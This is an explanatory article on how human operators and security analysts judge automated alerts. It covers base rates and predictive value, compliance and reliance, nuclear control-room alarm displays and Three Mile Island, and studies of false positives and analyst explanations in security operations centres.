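# How far human analysts trust pattern-based alerts from automated systems

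## What an alert tells an analyst, and what well-placed trust in it means

Automated monitoring systems go through more data than people could read and raise alerts about a small part of it. An alert is a message that something may need a person's attention. In a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, alerts concern logins and network traffic. On a hospital ward, they concern patients whose readings resemble the start of a dangerous infection. They concern temperatures and valves in the control room of a power station, and objects on radar in an air-defence unit. Somebody then has to decide which alerts to close, which to investigate and which to pass on, a process called triage.

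Many of these alerts are pattern-based, meaning the software raises them when data match a stored or learned pattern, or depart from the usual one. Plenty of harmless events look much like harmful ones in the data, so a match doesn't establish that the login belongs to a thief or that the patient has an infection. How much an analyst should trust a match can be worked out partly by arithmetic.

### From data to alert

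Suppose a company wants to detect people guessing its employees' passwords. Its servers record every login attempt, and monitoring software groups related records into events, such as all attempts on one account within five minutes. For each event, the software computes features such as the number of failures, the hour and the country the connection came from, and compares them with a pattern. The result is either a match or a score. If it is a score, someone has to set a threshold, and the software sends an alert for every event above it. An analyst who sees only the alert cannot tell whether the score was just above the threshold or far above it.

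The pattern can get into the system in three ways. One is for an expert to write it down, for instance as "more than twenty failed attempts in five minutes". Security engineers call a written pattern a signature. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper on software that looks for break-ins to computer systems, Axelsson (2000) notes that signatures catch known attacks promptly but have difficulty with unknown ones. A general signature covers more variations of the same attack than a narrow one, but it also matches more harmless activity.

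Developers can instead train a model on past events that people have labelled as attacks or harmless. Training adjusts the model's numerical settings until its scores separate the two groups. The pattern consists of these settings, which nobody wrote and which may have no short description in words.

The remaining way, anomaly detection, is to model only what is normal for a user or a machine and flag departures from it. For example, an account that has always connected from one office in the daytime triggers an alert when it connects from abroad at night. This method might catch an attack nobody has seen before, but Axelsson also notes that an attacker may be able to train the system to treat the intrusion as ordinary behaviour.

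An analyst who can read a signature can work out what else would fit it. For example, a signature for twenty failed logins in five minutes could also match a phone that still holds last month's password. Often, though, the rule is hidden, meaning that the analyst cannot see or cannot interpret the condition that triggers the alert. The vendor may treat the rule as a trade secret. The model may be too complex to read, which *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) describes as a persistent obstacle with deep learning systems, because they produce outputs without showing the steps that led to them. Or the defenders may want to keep the rule from attackers, who could otherwise stay just below the threshold. Axelsson doubted that a rule could stay secret from attackers once the product was on sale, since they can get hold of the product too. If he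 was right, the secrecy may mainly affect the analysts who have to judge the alerts.

### Four outcomes and one ratio

Each event is either an attack or harmless, and the software either raises an alert or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers below are for an imaginary network with 1,000,000 events a day, 100 of them attacks, and a detector that flags 99% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless events.

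| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit: 99 | False alarm: 9,999 |
| Silence | Miss: 1 | Correct silence: 989,901 |

An analyst looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are true. This is the positive predictive value, which Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, write as:

positive predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

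Here, 99 of the 10,098 alerts (about 1%) are true, even though the detector is 99% accurate.

The same quantity follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning "how often does an attack cause an alert?" into "how often does an alert mean an attack?". Let *b* be the base rate (the share of all events that are attacks), *d* the share of attacks that the software detects and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags. Then:

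positive predictive value = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If 1 event in 10,000 is an attack, then 1% of the harmless events far outnumber 99% of the attacks. Axelsson gets the same result from a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, which he admits surprised him. People tend to ignore the base rate, here 1 in 10,000, when they judge such cases by intuition, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

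A lower false alarm rate therefore helps a great deal, while a better detection rate barely helps. The next table shows the same imaginary network with different values for both rates.

| Harmless events flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are true, if the software detects 99% of attacks | The same, if it detects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% | 7% |
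| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% | 88% |

Axelsson worked through the example of a smaller installation, with a few dozen users, 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions a day that each leave traces in ten records. Treating every ten records as one event, he concluded that the software should flag at most one harmless event in 100,000. Even if it met that limit and detected every intrusion, only two alerts in three would be true. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher. Those detectors are now a quarter of a century old, and he acknowledges that his base rate was an assumption, but anyone can still use the formula with current figures.

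Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. At the extreme, a detector that flags everything catches every attack but also flags all harmless activity. Axelsson illustrates this in a footnote with a rule that counts anything with a big red nose as a clown, which identifies every clown but also includes Rudolph the reindeer.

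"False alarm" also covers two different cases. In one, the software was wrong. In the other, called a benign trigger, the rule matched what its author intended but the activity was legitimate, as when an administrator tests the company's own passwords. That test counts as a false alarm if the alert warns of an attack, and as a hit if the alert warns only of password guessing. A reported false alarm rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which condition was used in the count.

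The alerts are still useful. An alert raises the chance that a given event is an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 102, which narrows the search about a hundredfold. Most of the work of identifying attacks still falls to the analyst.

The negative predictive value is the share of a detector's silences that are correct. In the example it is about 99.9999%, almost entirely because attacks are so rare. A broken detector that never raised an alert would still be right about 99.99% of events, though it would miss all 100 attacks. An analyst who sees that quiet periods nearly always turn out well therefore learns that attacks on the network are rare, but learns very little about how well the detector works.

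### Trust, compliance and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, call that paper the most cited work on the subject but widen its definition to include cases where the person has nothing directly at stake.

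Lee and See define trust as an attitude. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. They sort the information that supports trust into three kinds: how the system performs, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which it was designed. When the rule behind an alert is hidden, the analyst lacks most of the information about process and has the track record and the vendor's description to go on. Citing research on trust between people, Lee and See note that trust supported by only one kind of information can be fragile.

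Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had students sort items in a simulated production task with the help of a warning indicator, and saw signs that their trust in it had two dimensions. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) sets out the distinction between compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting as the system advises when it raises an alert. Reliance is taking its silence, or its "all clear", as a reason not to check. Lee and See use "reliance" for any dependence on automation, but Meyer's narrower sense is more useful for alerts, because compliance should depend on the positive predictive value and reliance on the negative one. On the imaginary network, a sensible analyst would therefore comply little with the detector but rely on it a good deal. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether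 real people separate the two this clearly.

Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and undertrust falls short of it. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", which is a little unfortunate because distrust of a bad system is good calibration. Trust also has to be specific, which Lee and See define as attaching to a particular function of a system or changing as conditions change. An analyst with specific trust might trust one signature's alerts immediately, doubt another's, and doubt both during the monthly software update. An analyst with a single level of trust for the whole product will misjudge most of its rules, even if that level is right on average.

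Analysts need feedback to learn how far to trust alerts. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, model calibration as ordinary learning from experience. Their simulated operator stores each encounter as a set of cues, a choice and an outcome, and forms its next expectation by blending similar encounters, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones. If people learn roughly this way, alerts with a low predictive value make calibration difficult. An analyst who checks 50 alerts on the imaginary network has about a 61% chance of finding no attack, and could then reasonably conclude that the detector is useless. Analysts also learn nothing from alerts that nobody opens or missed attacks that nobody discovers. Poor feedback is one plausible cause of the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly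 or less often to true alerts after many false ones.

Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people follow automated advice instead of searching for evidence themselves. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, trace the phrase to experiments with pilots in simulated flights and connect the two errors found there with Meyer's terms. Undue compliance leads people to act on a wrong alert (an error of commission), and undue reliance leads them to do nothing because no alert came (an error of omission).

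Lebiere and colleagues say automation bias can result from overestimating a tool, but Alberdi and colleagues do not accept overtrust as a general explanation. In their study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the bias appeared even though users said they mistrusted the software. They list other causes of the same error. Examining false prompts may leave a user too little time to finish searching the rest of the image. A user who has correctly learned that unmarked areas usually contain nothing suspicious will search those areas less, and will then miss whatever the software misses.

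If no attack is under way in 999,999 of every million cases where the system stays silent, one missed attack does not show that an analyst who relied on that silence trusted the system too much. Judging that requires comparing the analyst's behaviour with the system's record and the harm a miss could do, as both stood before the attack. Even when misses are rare, one could do enough harm to justify an independent check.

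### Why questionnaires and logs disagree

Researchers measure trust mainly by asking people about it or by recording what they do. Alberdi and colleagues cite studies in which stated trust predicted use of a tool very well. The two measures can still give different results, and when they do, neither is simply wrong.

Some of the gap between attitude and action comes from other factors. Lee and See mention workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the automation and a person's confidence in doing the job unaided. *Trust Us*, a conference paper on definitions of trust in AI, adds perceived risk, which a person weighs against the attitude to form an intention. An analyst may think well of a detector and still verify its alert before shutting down a hospital's network. Rules also affect what people do. Pilots are strictly instructed to treat every message from their collision-avoidance system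 as genuine and urgent, so even perfect compliance would be almost no evidence of what they think of the system.

Asking analysts for a single rating of how far they trust a system may also be too coarse. An analyst may trust the system when it raises no alert, doubt the alerts it does raise, and make an exception for one particular rule. People can also be wrong about how well their trust matches a system's performance. Rehman surveyed 342 users of AI systems in South Korea in May and June 2026 and found that those who judged their trust to be well matched to a system's performance reported depending on it more. The survey did not measure how the systems performed, so, as Rehman stresses, it cannot show whether these users should depend on them more.

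Analysts' behaviour is also hard to interpret because they may not have time to check every alert. In the imaginary network, if each check takes ten minutes, checking all 10,098 daily alerts would take 1,683 hours, or about 210 eight-hour shifts. A team of five has time for 240 checks a day. If they chose alerts at random, they would find two or three of the 99 attacks that the software detected.

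Now suppose that the team knows the predictive value of each rule. One rule produces 100 of the day's alerts, and half of those are true. The other 9,998 alerts contain the remaining 49 attacks, about one in 200. If the team checks every alert from the first rule and spends its other 140 checks elsewhere, it finds about 51 attacks. This is calibrated trust when time is short, although a log showing more than 97 in 100 alerts unopened would look like gross undertrust to someone who didn't know the predictive values.

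This argument depends on the shortage of time, and a low predictive value alone would not support it. Even if the team picks alerts at random, it needs about 102 checks, or 17 hours, to find one attack, and that time is well spent if an undetected attack would take weeks to repair. An organisation in that position should hire people or fix the rule before it credits its analysts with good judgement. Manzey and colleagues also point out that where other data are available, people can cross-check an alert instead of simply complying with it or ignoring it, and a thirty-second look at a second source changes the calculation. An intruder who learns which alerts a team never opens can also hide activity behind those alerts. Axelsson cites a piece of burglars' advice, in print since 1948, that the best time to tackle an alarm system is during normal working hours, when the staff have grown used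 to false alarms.

### Four ways to misread an alert

An analyst whose trust is well calibrated on average can still misattribute a particular alert. Four kinds of misattribution occur in practice, and each can occur without the others. Suppose an alert reports a burst of failed logins at night. The analyst may be wrong about why the alert fired, believing that the foreign address triggered it when the rule only counts failures. The analyst may be wrong about what the object is and mistake a faulty backup program for an intruder, as an air-defence operator might mistake an aircraft for a missile. If there really is an intruder, the analyst may blame the wrong group. The analyst may also be wrong about whether the system has intentions, and think it suspects something or wants to warn. Lucas and colleagues follow Lee and See in holding that automation has no intentions, and add that users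 may infer what a machine "would" intend from what they believe about its designers. That inference can be reasonable when it concerns the designers. When the user attributes the motive to the machine itself, it becomes anthropomorphism, the ascription of human intentions, feelings or understanding to a thing that may lack them.

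## Control-room operators who read alarms as patterns

Operators in a nuclear control room can usually find out why an alarm (their word for an alert) went off, but they still have to work out what has gone wrong. Sensors all over the plant measure temperatures, pressures, flows and water levels, and when a reading passes a fixed limit, called the setpoint, a tone sounds and a message lights up. Anyone in the room can look up that rule. But low flow in a pipe could come from a stopped pump, a closed valve, a leak or a broken flow meter. Most of these faults would set off other alarms too, so operators work out the fault from the combination. They do this pattern matching themselves, because the software does little more than compare readings with setpoints.

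### Tiles and lists

In older control rooms, alarms appear on a panel of tiles, small windows each printed with one message that light up when their alarm is active. Because the tiles never move, an operator who has seen a certain pump stop a few times knows roughly what shape the lit tiles make, and may recognise it from across the room before reading a word. The dark tiles also help. If the tile for a stopped pump is lit but the one for low flow is dark, the pump may not have stopped.

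Computer screens introduced the message list, which typically shows active alarms line by line in order of arrival. A list can give each alarm's time, setpoint and measured value, and it takes up little space in a plant with thousands of possible alarms. But alarms have no fixed places on the list, so the same fault can look different each time. Its messages arrive mixed with those of other faults, and the operator has to read them, remember the ones that have scrolled away and piece the combination together. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton and colleagues, cites an estimate that between 50 and 300 alarms may arrive every minute in a major nuclear incident. On a screen with room for 40 lines, each message would stay in view for 48 seconds at the lower rate and 8 seconds at the higher.

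*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000) reviews several experiments that compared alarm display formats. In a 1984 experiment by Kragt, 24 chemical-plant trainees ran a simulated process using tiles, a screen that resembled the tile panel, and a screen that listed messages in sequence. They did worst with the sequence, especially when there were many alarms, and the proposed explanation was that they had trouble recognising patterns in it. Since one of the better displays was also a screen, the layout seems to matter more than the hardware.

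In a 1992 test for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, fifteen licensed operators also got information more quickly and easily from tiles than from a screen. A 1987 test found no clear advantage for tiles in detecting abnormal events. But only four of its ten participants were operators, and it compared tiles with an overview display of the plant, which is a stronger alternative than a plain list.

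The NRC's own experiment was more realistic, and it did not show that tiles were clearly better. Six two-person crews of professional operators each completed 16 trials on a full simulator at Halden in Norway, with different displays and different amounts of alarm filtering. Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, and the choice of display made little difference to performance. The NRC attributes this to all the displays being well designed and to operators turning to other information when one display worked poorly for them. With only six crews, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

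The operators abandoned the message list when there were many alarms, and they wanted the key alarms on tiles. Later in a disturbance they preferred the list, because the order of the alarms helped them see what had started it. They also complained that new alarms were hard to find once too many tiles were lit.

The NRC used these results to revise NUREG-0700, the guidelines its staff use to review control rooms. The third revision still covers alarm systems. Industry guidance also combines the formats. EPRI's *Advanced Control Room Alarm System* pairs fixed, always-visible alarms for the plant and its main systems with a message list and more detailed graphics. These comparisons are all at least 25 years old, so they are better evidence about fixed alarm positions versus scrolling text than about present-day screens.

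### Sorting alarms on an ordinary day

Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns studied whether monitoring a nuclear plant during normal operation is mainly a matter of waiting for rare signals. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997) reports that they observed and interviewed 27 operators at two Canadian plants for more than 200 hours. In their fuller account, *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* (2000), they conclude that the main difficulty is picking out the findings worth pursuing from a noisy background, rather than detecting faint signals in a quiet one.

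Much of that noise comes from nuisance alarms, which need no response. Some are false alarms caused by drifting or broken sensors, and others are set off by real but harmless conditions. Operators often need to know what else is going on to tell them apart from serious alarms. In the NRC's example, low pressure is a fault during normal operation but expected during start-up. An operator who knows that a technician is testing a pump will expect certain alarms from it, and will notice if an extra one arrives or an expected one doesn't. Security analysts use similar knowledge of their own network.

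The operators also adapted the control room to remove meaningless changes from the displays, make important readings stand out and create information that the designers had not provided. Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, calls this finishing the design. An operator might leave one chart recorder's door open so that it is easy to spot in a row of identical recorders, or shift a setpoint for an hour so that an alarm sounds when a tank has drained to the right level. Such a cue works well for the person who made it, but the next shift could misread it badly if nobody mentions it at the handover.

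Both plants relied largely on older instruments, so the operators' habits may have depended on them. For *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain* (2001), Vicente, Roth and Mumaw spent about 88 hours with eleven operators at a more computerised plant to study the effect of control-room technology. They found that the operators still actively managed their workload but needed to know more about the interface itself.

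These studies describe what operators do, and they explain very well how a person can work all day among alarms that mostly mean nothing. They do not report how many of the dismissed alarms were rightly dismissed, so they cannot show how far to trust an operator's judgement that an alarm is a nuisance.

### What recognition consists of

The classic experiment on expert pattern recognition used chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a board for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the position from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage.

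A better general memory would have helped the master with both real and random boards. Chase and Simon concluded that the master saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as a single item. Their experiment had only three players, but other researchers have repeated it many times. Gobet and Simon (1996) reviewed later experiments and found that strong players still have a small advantage on random boards, though much smaller than on real ones.

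The same idea explains why a fixed panel could help. Someone who has often seen a reactor shut down may see fifty lit tiles as one familiar event plus two tiles that don't belong to it, while a newcomer sees fifty separate tiles. A list makes the familiar event harder to see because it breaks up the arrangement. Experience helps much less if two faults happen at once, since they could produce a combination that is new to everybody.

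After recognising a situation, a person still has to decide what to do about it. In the 1980s Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions and found that they usually recognised the kind of fire and took the first action that seemed workable. They seldom compared options. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision.

Suppose a control-room operator sees the alarm tiles for a stopped water pump. These cues make the situation look familiar, so the operator expects flow to drop and a water level downstream to start falling, and thinks of starting the standby pump. The operator tests this action by imagining it, considering whether the standby pump has power, whether its valve is open, and what happens to the level in the meantime. If the imagined sequence works, the operator goes ahead. If it doesn't, the operator changes the plan or thinks of another. If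 the plant doesn't behave as expected, for example if flow stays normal, the operator should reconsider whether the first pump has stopped.

Klein's evidence came mainly from people describing their own thinking afterwards, and such accounts can make the thinking seem more orderly than it was. The model is still useful for identifying the point at which someone who has recognised the wrong pattern could discover the mistake.

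### The wrong pattern at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, and water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut. They relied too much on an "all clear" because they misunderstood what the light measured.

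More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded the alarms ran more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, so the crew could not easily reconstruct the order of events.

The alarms did have fixed places, but a second inquiry, led by Rogovin, called their locations almost random and found the alarms of little use because so many were flashing. The panel was also crowded on ordinary days. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, which would make a pattern hard to see. One button silenced every tone and stopped every light from flashing, which made it harder to tell new alarms from old.

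Even so, the crew recognised a pattern. The water level in the pressurizer was rising, and they had learned to keep that tank from filling completely, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. In Klein's terms, the cue led directly to a familiar action. Their expectations should have revealed the mistake, because pressure normally rises as a closed system fills with water, and here it was falling. The reactor was losing water. As the pressure dropped, steam formed in the hot cooling system and pushed water up into the pressurizer, towards the open valve. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the water supply.

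Alarm floods outlasted the accident. Hundreds of alarms often follow within minutes when a reactor shuts down suddenly, as EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003) notes. The obvious remedy is to filter out the alarms that add nothing, but the tests that the NRC reviews give mixed results:

- In a simulator study from 1985, crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario and 51% of those that came late. A filter that removed about half the alarms barely helped.
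- A Japanese system that marked alarms by priority did help. Nine crews of three operators noticed a second fault faster in three of four scenarios, though they identified the first fault no faster.
- When the 1992 EPRI test suppressed the alarms that normally follow a shutdown, operators missed half as many unusual ones. One operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helped the crew understand events.

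That objection is reasonable if operators use the expected pattern to confirm that a shutdown is going normally. The crews at Halden liked heavy filtering, which removed about 75% of alarms, but also wanted a way to call up the removed alarms.

### When an operator's intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman, who had long studied the errors of intuitive judgement, and Klein, who had long studied its successes, agreed on two conditions under which an experienced person's intuition is likely to be sound. The environment has to be regular, so that the cues a person can notice go with particular outcomes. The person also needs long practice with prompt and clear feedback to learn which cues go with which outcomes. Firefighters often meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or predict politics years ahead usually don't, however experienced they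 are.

A nuclear plant behaves regularly because the same physics applies every day, so a stopped pump reduces flow every time. Its alarms are less regular. If engineers put a setpoint too close to the normal value, ordinary drift will trigger the alarm, which then tells the operator little about the pump. A rare combination of faults also follows the same physics, but that regularity is little help to a crew that has never seen the alarms it produces.

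Operators get good feedback on everyday alarms. An operator who blames an alarm on maintenance can check another instrument or phone the technician, and learn within minutes whether that explanation was right. Operators get almost no such practice with serious accidents, just as Patriot missile crews seldom face a real missile. Simulators can provide some of that practice, but only for faults that someone thought to include. Before 1979, the NRC had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system and paid too little attention to small ones like the stuck valve.

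Operators can also learn from accidents at other plants, but in this case the lessons never reached them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water supply. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

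An operator's reading of a routine alarm therefore deserves a good deal of trust, much more than the same operator's reading of a rare accident, though the operator may feel equally sure of both. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence depends largely on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind, and a false story can be coherent and come to mind easily. At Three Mile Island, a light that seemed to show a closed valve was consistent with a water level that seemed to show a full system. A colleague's confidence is a less useful guide to how far to trust their reading than how often they have seen such an event and how the outcome became known.

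A crew in the middle of an emergency has little time and must act on some interpretation of the plant's condition. The NRC describes operators as confirming an unlikely alarm with other instruments before they accept it. That habit would catch a wrong diagnosis only if they also looked for readings that could contradict it, such as the falling pressure at Three Mile Island in 1979. After the accident, American plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms such as low pressure or poor cooling without first identifying the fault.

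## Security analysts who know their own false alarms

Unlike a control-room crew, security analysts usually have to know the cause of a symptom before they can respond to it. A computer that tries to contact every other machine on a network may belong to an intruder looking for a way in, or it may be running the company's weekly scan for weak spots. The analyst has to find out which, and with practice many can tell at a glance. Until recently, researchers had done little to check whether analysts can also explain how they tell.

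### From the queue to a verdict

Detection tools across the network apply their own rules and send the results to a central SIEM (security information and event management) system, which also receives ordinary records of logins and connections. Analysts write further SIEM rules that combine several sources to detect patterns such as a burst of failed logins followed by a successful login from abroad. When a rule matches, the SIEM adds an alert to a queue.

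A first-tier analyst, typically a junior one, opens the alert. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, distinguish four kinds of information that analysts use at this point. The first is whether the alert is relevant, since an attack that works only on Linux cannot harm a Windows machine. The second is earlier instances of the same alert and any others that fired around the same time. The third is the machine itself and how it normally behaves, and the fourth is evidence that an attack took place and succeeded. If the alert still looks suspicious, the analyst passes it with notes to a more experienced second-tier colleague, and otherwise closes it. Many centres don't prescribe which of these checks to make, so analysts follow their own habits.

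Suppose an alert about network scanning arrives at 2 a.m. every Sunday, always naming the same server and always followed by minor alerts from the machines that server has contacted. An analyst who has seen this ten times will recognise the company's own scanner from the time, the server and the alerts that follow, and close the alert in seconds. The same alert on a Wednesday, or from a receptionist's laptop, would need a proper look. But an intruder who took over the scanning server and worked at the usual time would produce much the same pattern, so the analyst could dismiss a real attack.

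Analysts' knowledge of their own false alarms also goes out of date. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), one analyst described a flood of unfamiliar traffic that the networking team could not explain either. Somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another analyst's centre was caught out when a customer's network went quiet every Friday, because it did not know that Friday was part of the weekend there.

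### What counts as a false positive

Alahmadi and her colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres. They then interviewed 21 people from seven centres, five of them in the UK, for about an hour each. Senior managers helped arrange the interviews, so the sample is not random.

In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often detected a security event when there had not been one, and two disagreed. The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate. One survey respondent said that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, while another said 50 in every 200.

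In the interviews, "false positive" covered both software errors and benign triggers. For example, a rule that flags outdated versions of Java is right every time, but many companies knowingly run outdated Java. Some cases are hard to classify. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The rule matched the specified text, but nobody had attacked the database. The centre could not switch the rule off, because a real attacker might use the same words.

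Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most so-called false positives are benign triggers. They did not count alerts, though, and this conclusion depends heavily on what a few experienced interviewees told them. From the interviewees' complaints they also derived five qualities that an alert should have:

- Reliable: the rule avoids features that attackers can easily change, such as an internet address, and isn't so broad that it matches everything.
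- Explainable: the analyst can see why the alert fired.
- Analytical: the system draws on analysts' own reasoning and helps them to pursue their questions.
- Contextual: the alert takes account of the network and the business, including its working hours.
- Transferable: the organisation can adapt the system to its own network.

Analysts most need an explanation for an alert when they cannot see the rule behind it. Several interviewees complained about commercial tools with secret logic and one-line alert descriptions, and one said he could not respect an alert that came without a reason. They had more respect for the SIEM rules that analysts had written for their own network. That preference makes sense because analysts can read those rules, but they may also think well of a rule because they wrote it, and the interviews could not show whether these rules were more accurate.

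Three years earlier, Kokulu and colleagues had interviewed 18 people in security operations centres and apparently reached the opposite conclusion. According to Alahmadi and her co-authors, practitioners in that study did not see false positives as a significant problem. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the study similarly but adds that the interviewees worried about the volume of unfiltered alerts. Kersten and colleagues, however, list high false-positive rates among the problems that Kokulu's team found.

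Different definitions of "false positive" could explain much of this disagreement. People who use the term only for mistakes by the software can complain about too many alerts and still say that false positives are not a problem. The two studies also asked about different things. The survey asked about frequency, and a frequent alert may not be much of a problem if it takes ten seconds to close. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither team put both definitions to the same people.

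### 115 million alerts and eleven break-ins

Yang's team worked with the nine-person security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022, not counting a gap of a few months in 2020. The centre also had reports on 227 successful attacks going back to 2002, but only 11 of them happened in the period for which the researchers had alerts.

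In the later part of the period, the monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day. An automatic system dealt with 45% of them, mostly by blocking the address responsible. That left nearly 14,000 a day, or about 1,500 for each of the team's nine members if all of them had worked every day. The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
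|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attacks that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

About one in 13,000 of these alerts (0.01%) pointed to a successful break-in, but at least 27% pointed to hostile activity of some kind. The 0.01% depends heavily on one attack, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 break-in alerts, while two other attacks produced the rest. If that intruder had set off only a few alerts, the share would have been about a hundredth as large.

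The figure for benign triggers includes 2.7 million alerts caused by outside firms that the centre had hired to test its defences, which fits the usual meaning of the term. But it also includes 2.6 million notices that the monitor had failed to record something, which have nothing to do with suspicious activity.

The staff did not know all their own false alarms. Two analysts had to go through the alerts category by category with the researchers, and they still could not explain a quarter of them. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a test program that a member of the security team had set up but not documented.

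Network alerts led the centre to seven of the 11 break-ins. Account holders noticed two others, and other tools or outside parties revealed the remaining two. In seven of the 11 cases the intruder had used an existing user's account, and on a network open to researchers worldwide, a login from abroad looks normal. The alerts that helped mostly came after the intruder was inside and had started scanning or guessing passwords.

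In the noisiest attack, an intruder got into a database server at 3.42 one morning in November 2021 through an account that had no password, without triggering an alert. Two minutes later the server began scanning 250 outside machines and the first alert arrived, followed by about 1,100 more over the next three and a half hours. A typical machine on that network averages 0.14 alerts in four hours, so the pattern was obvious, but an analyst only recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7.11. The same intruder had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier and caused five alerts, which nobody could have been expected to pick out.

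Yang and colleagues suggest that analysts look for machines with rare combinations of alerts. All three attacks they could test stood out in this way. Three attacks are too few to show how well the method would work on new ones, but experienced analysts already do something similar when they notice an alert alongside others that don't usually accompany it.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports an April 2025 test of how well analysts understood their own verdicts. The researchers gave 12 full-time analysts at a security operations centre in German-speaking Europe six cases built from real alerts from that centre, a few weeks old so that nobody would remember them. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes, and they could not use AI or talk to one another. For each case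 they decided whether the alert was true or false and wrote down why.

Three reviewers then judged the explanations. A valid explanation had to show that the analyst understood the cause or be useful to a colleague. Explanations that only repeated the alert's name or accompanied a wrong verdict did not count. The reviewers agreed on 82% of judgements before discussing the rest.

| Case | Correct verdict | Analysts who gave it (of 12) | Valid explanations |
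|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by the centre's own scanner | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' connections to outside machines | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to a server that controls malware | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated messages on an unstable wireless network | False | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script that security software had quarantined | True | 10 | 4 |

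Of the 72 verdicts, 60 (83%) were correct. The analysts explained 57 of these, and the researchers count 22 of the explanations (39%) as valid, although their results for the individual cases add up to 23.

The developers' connections produced the widest gap between correct verdicts and valid reasons. The SIEM had raised four alerts, based on 1,340 events over 48 hours, because machines inside the company were connecting to outside addresses. The alerts were false because the machines belonged to developers and a firewall rule written specially for developers had allowed the traffic. An analyst could find the machines' owners in the company's equipment database and the rule in the firewall log. Eleven analysts gave the right verdict, but only one gave a valid reason, "developer test", which was so brief that one reviewer first marked it wrong. Eight gave reasons that the reviewers rejected,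 and two gave none.

One of the eight wrote "download Ubuntu", meaning that somebody was downloading an operating system. This was correct but incomplete. The centre considers such downloads worth investigating because they can hide malicious activity. An analyst who dismisses the alert as only a download will probably close the next one too, even if it comes from a machine in the accounts department.

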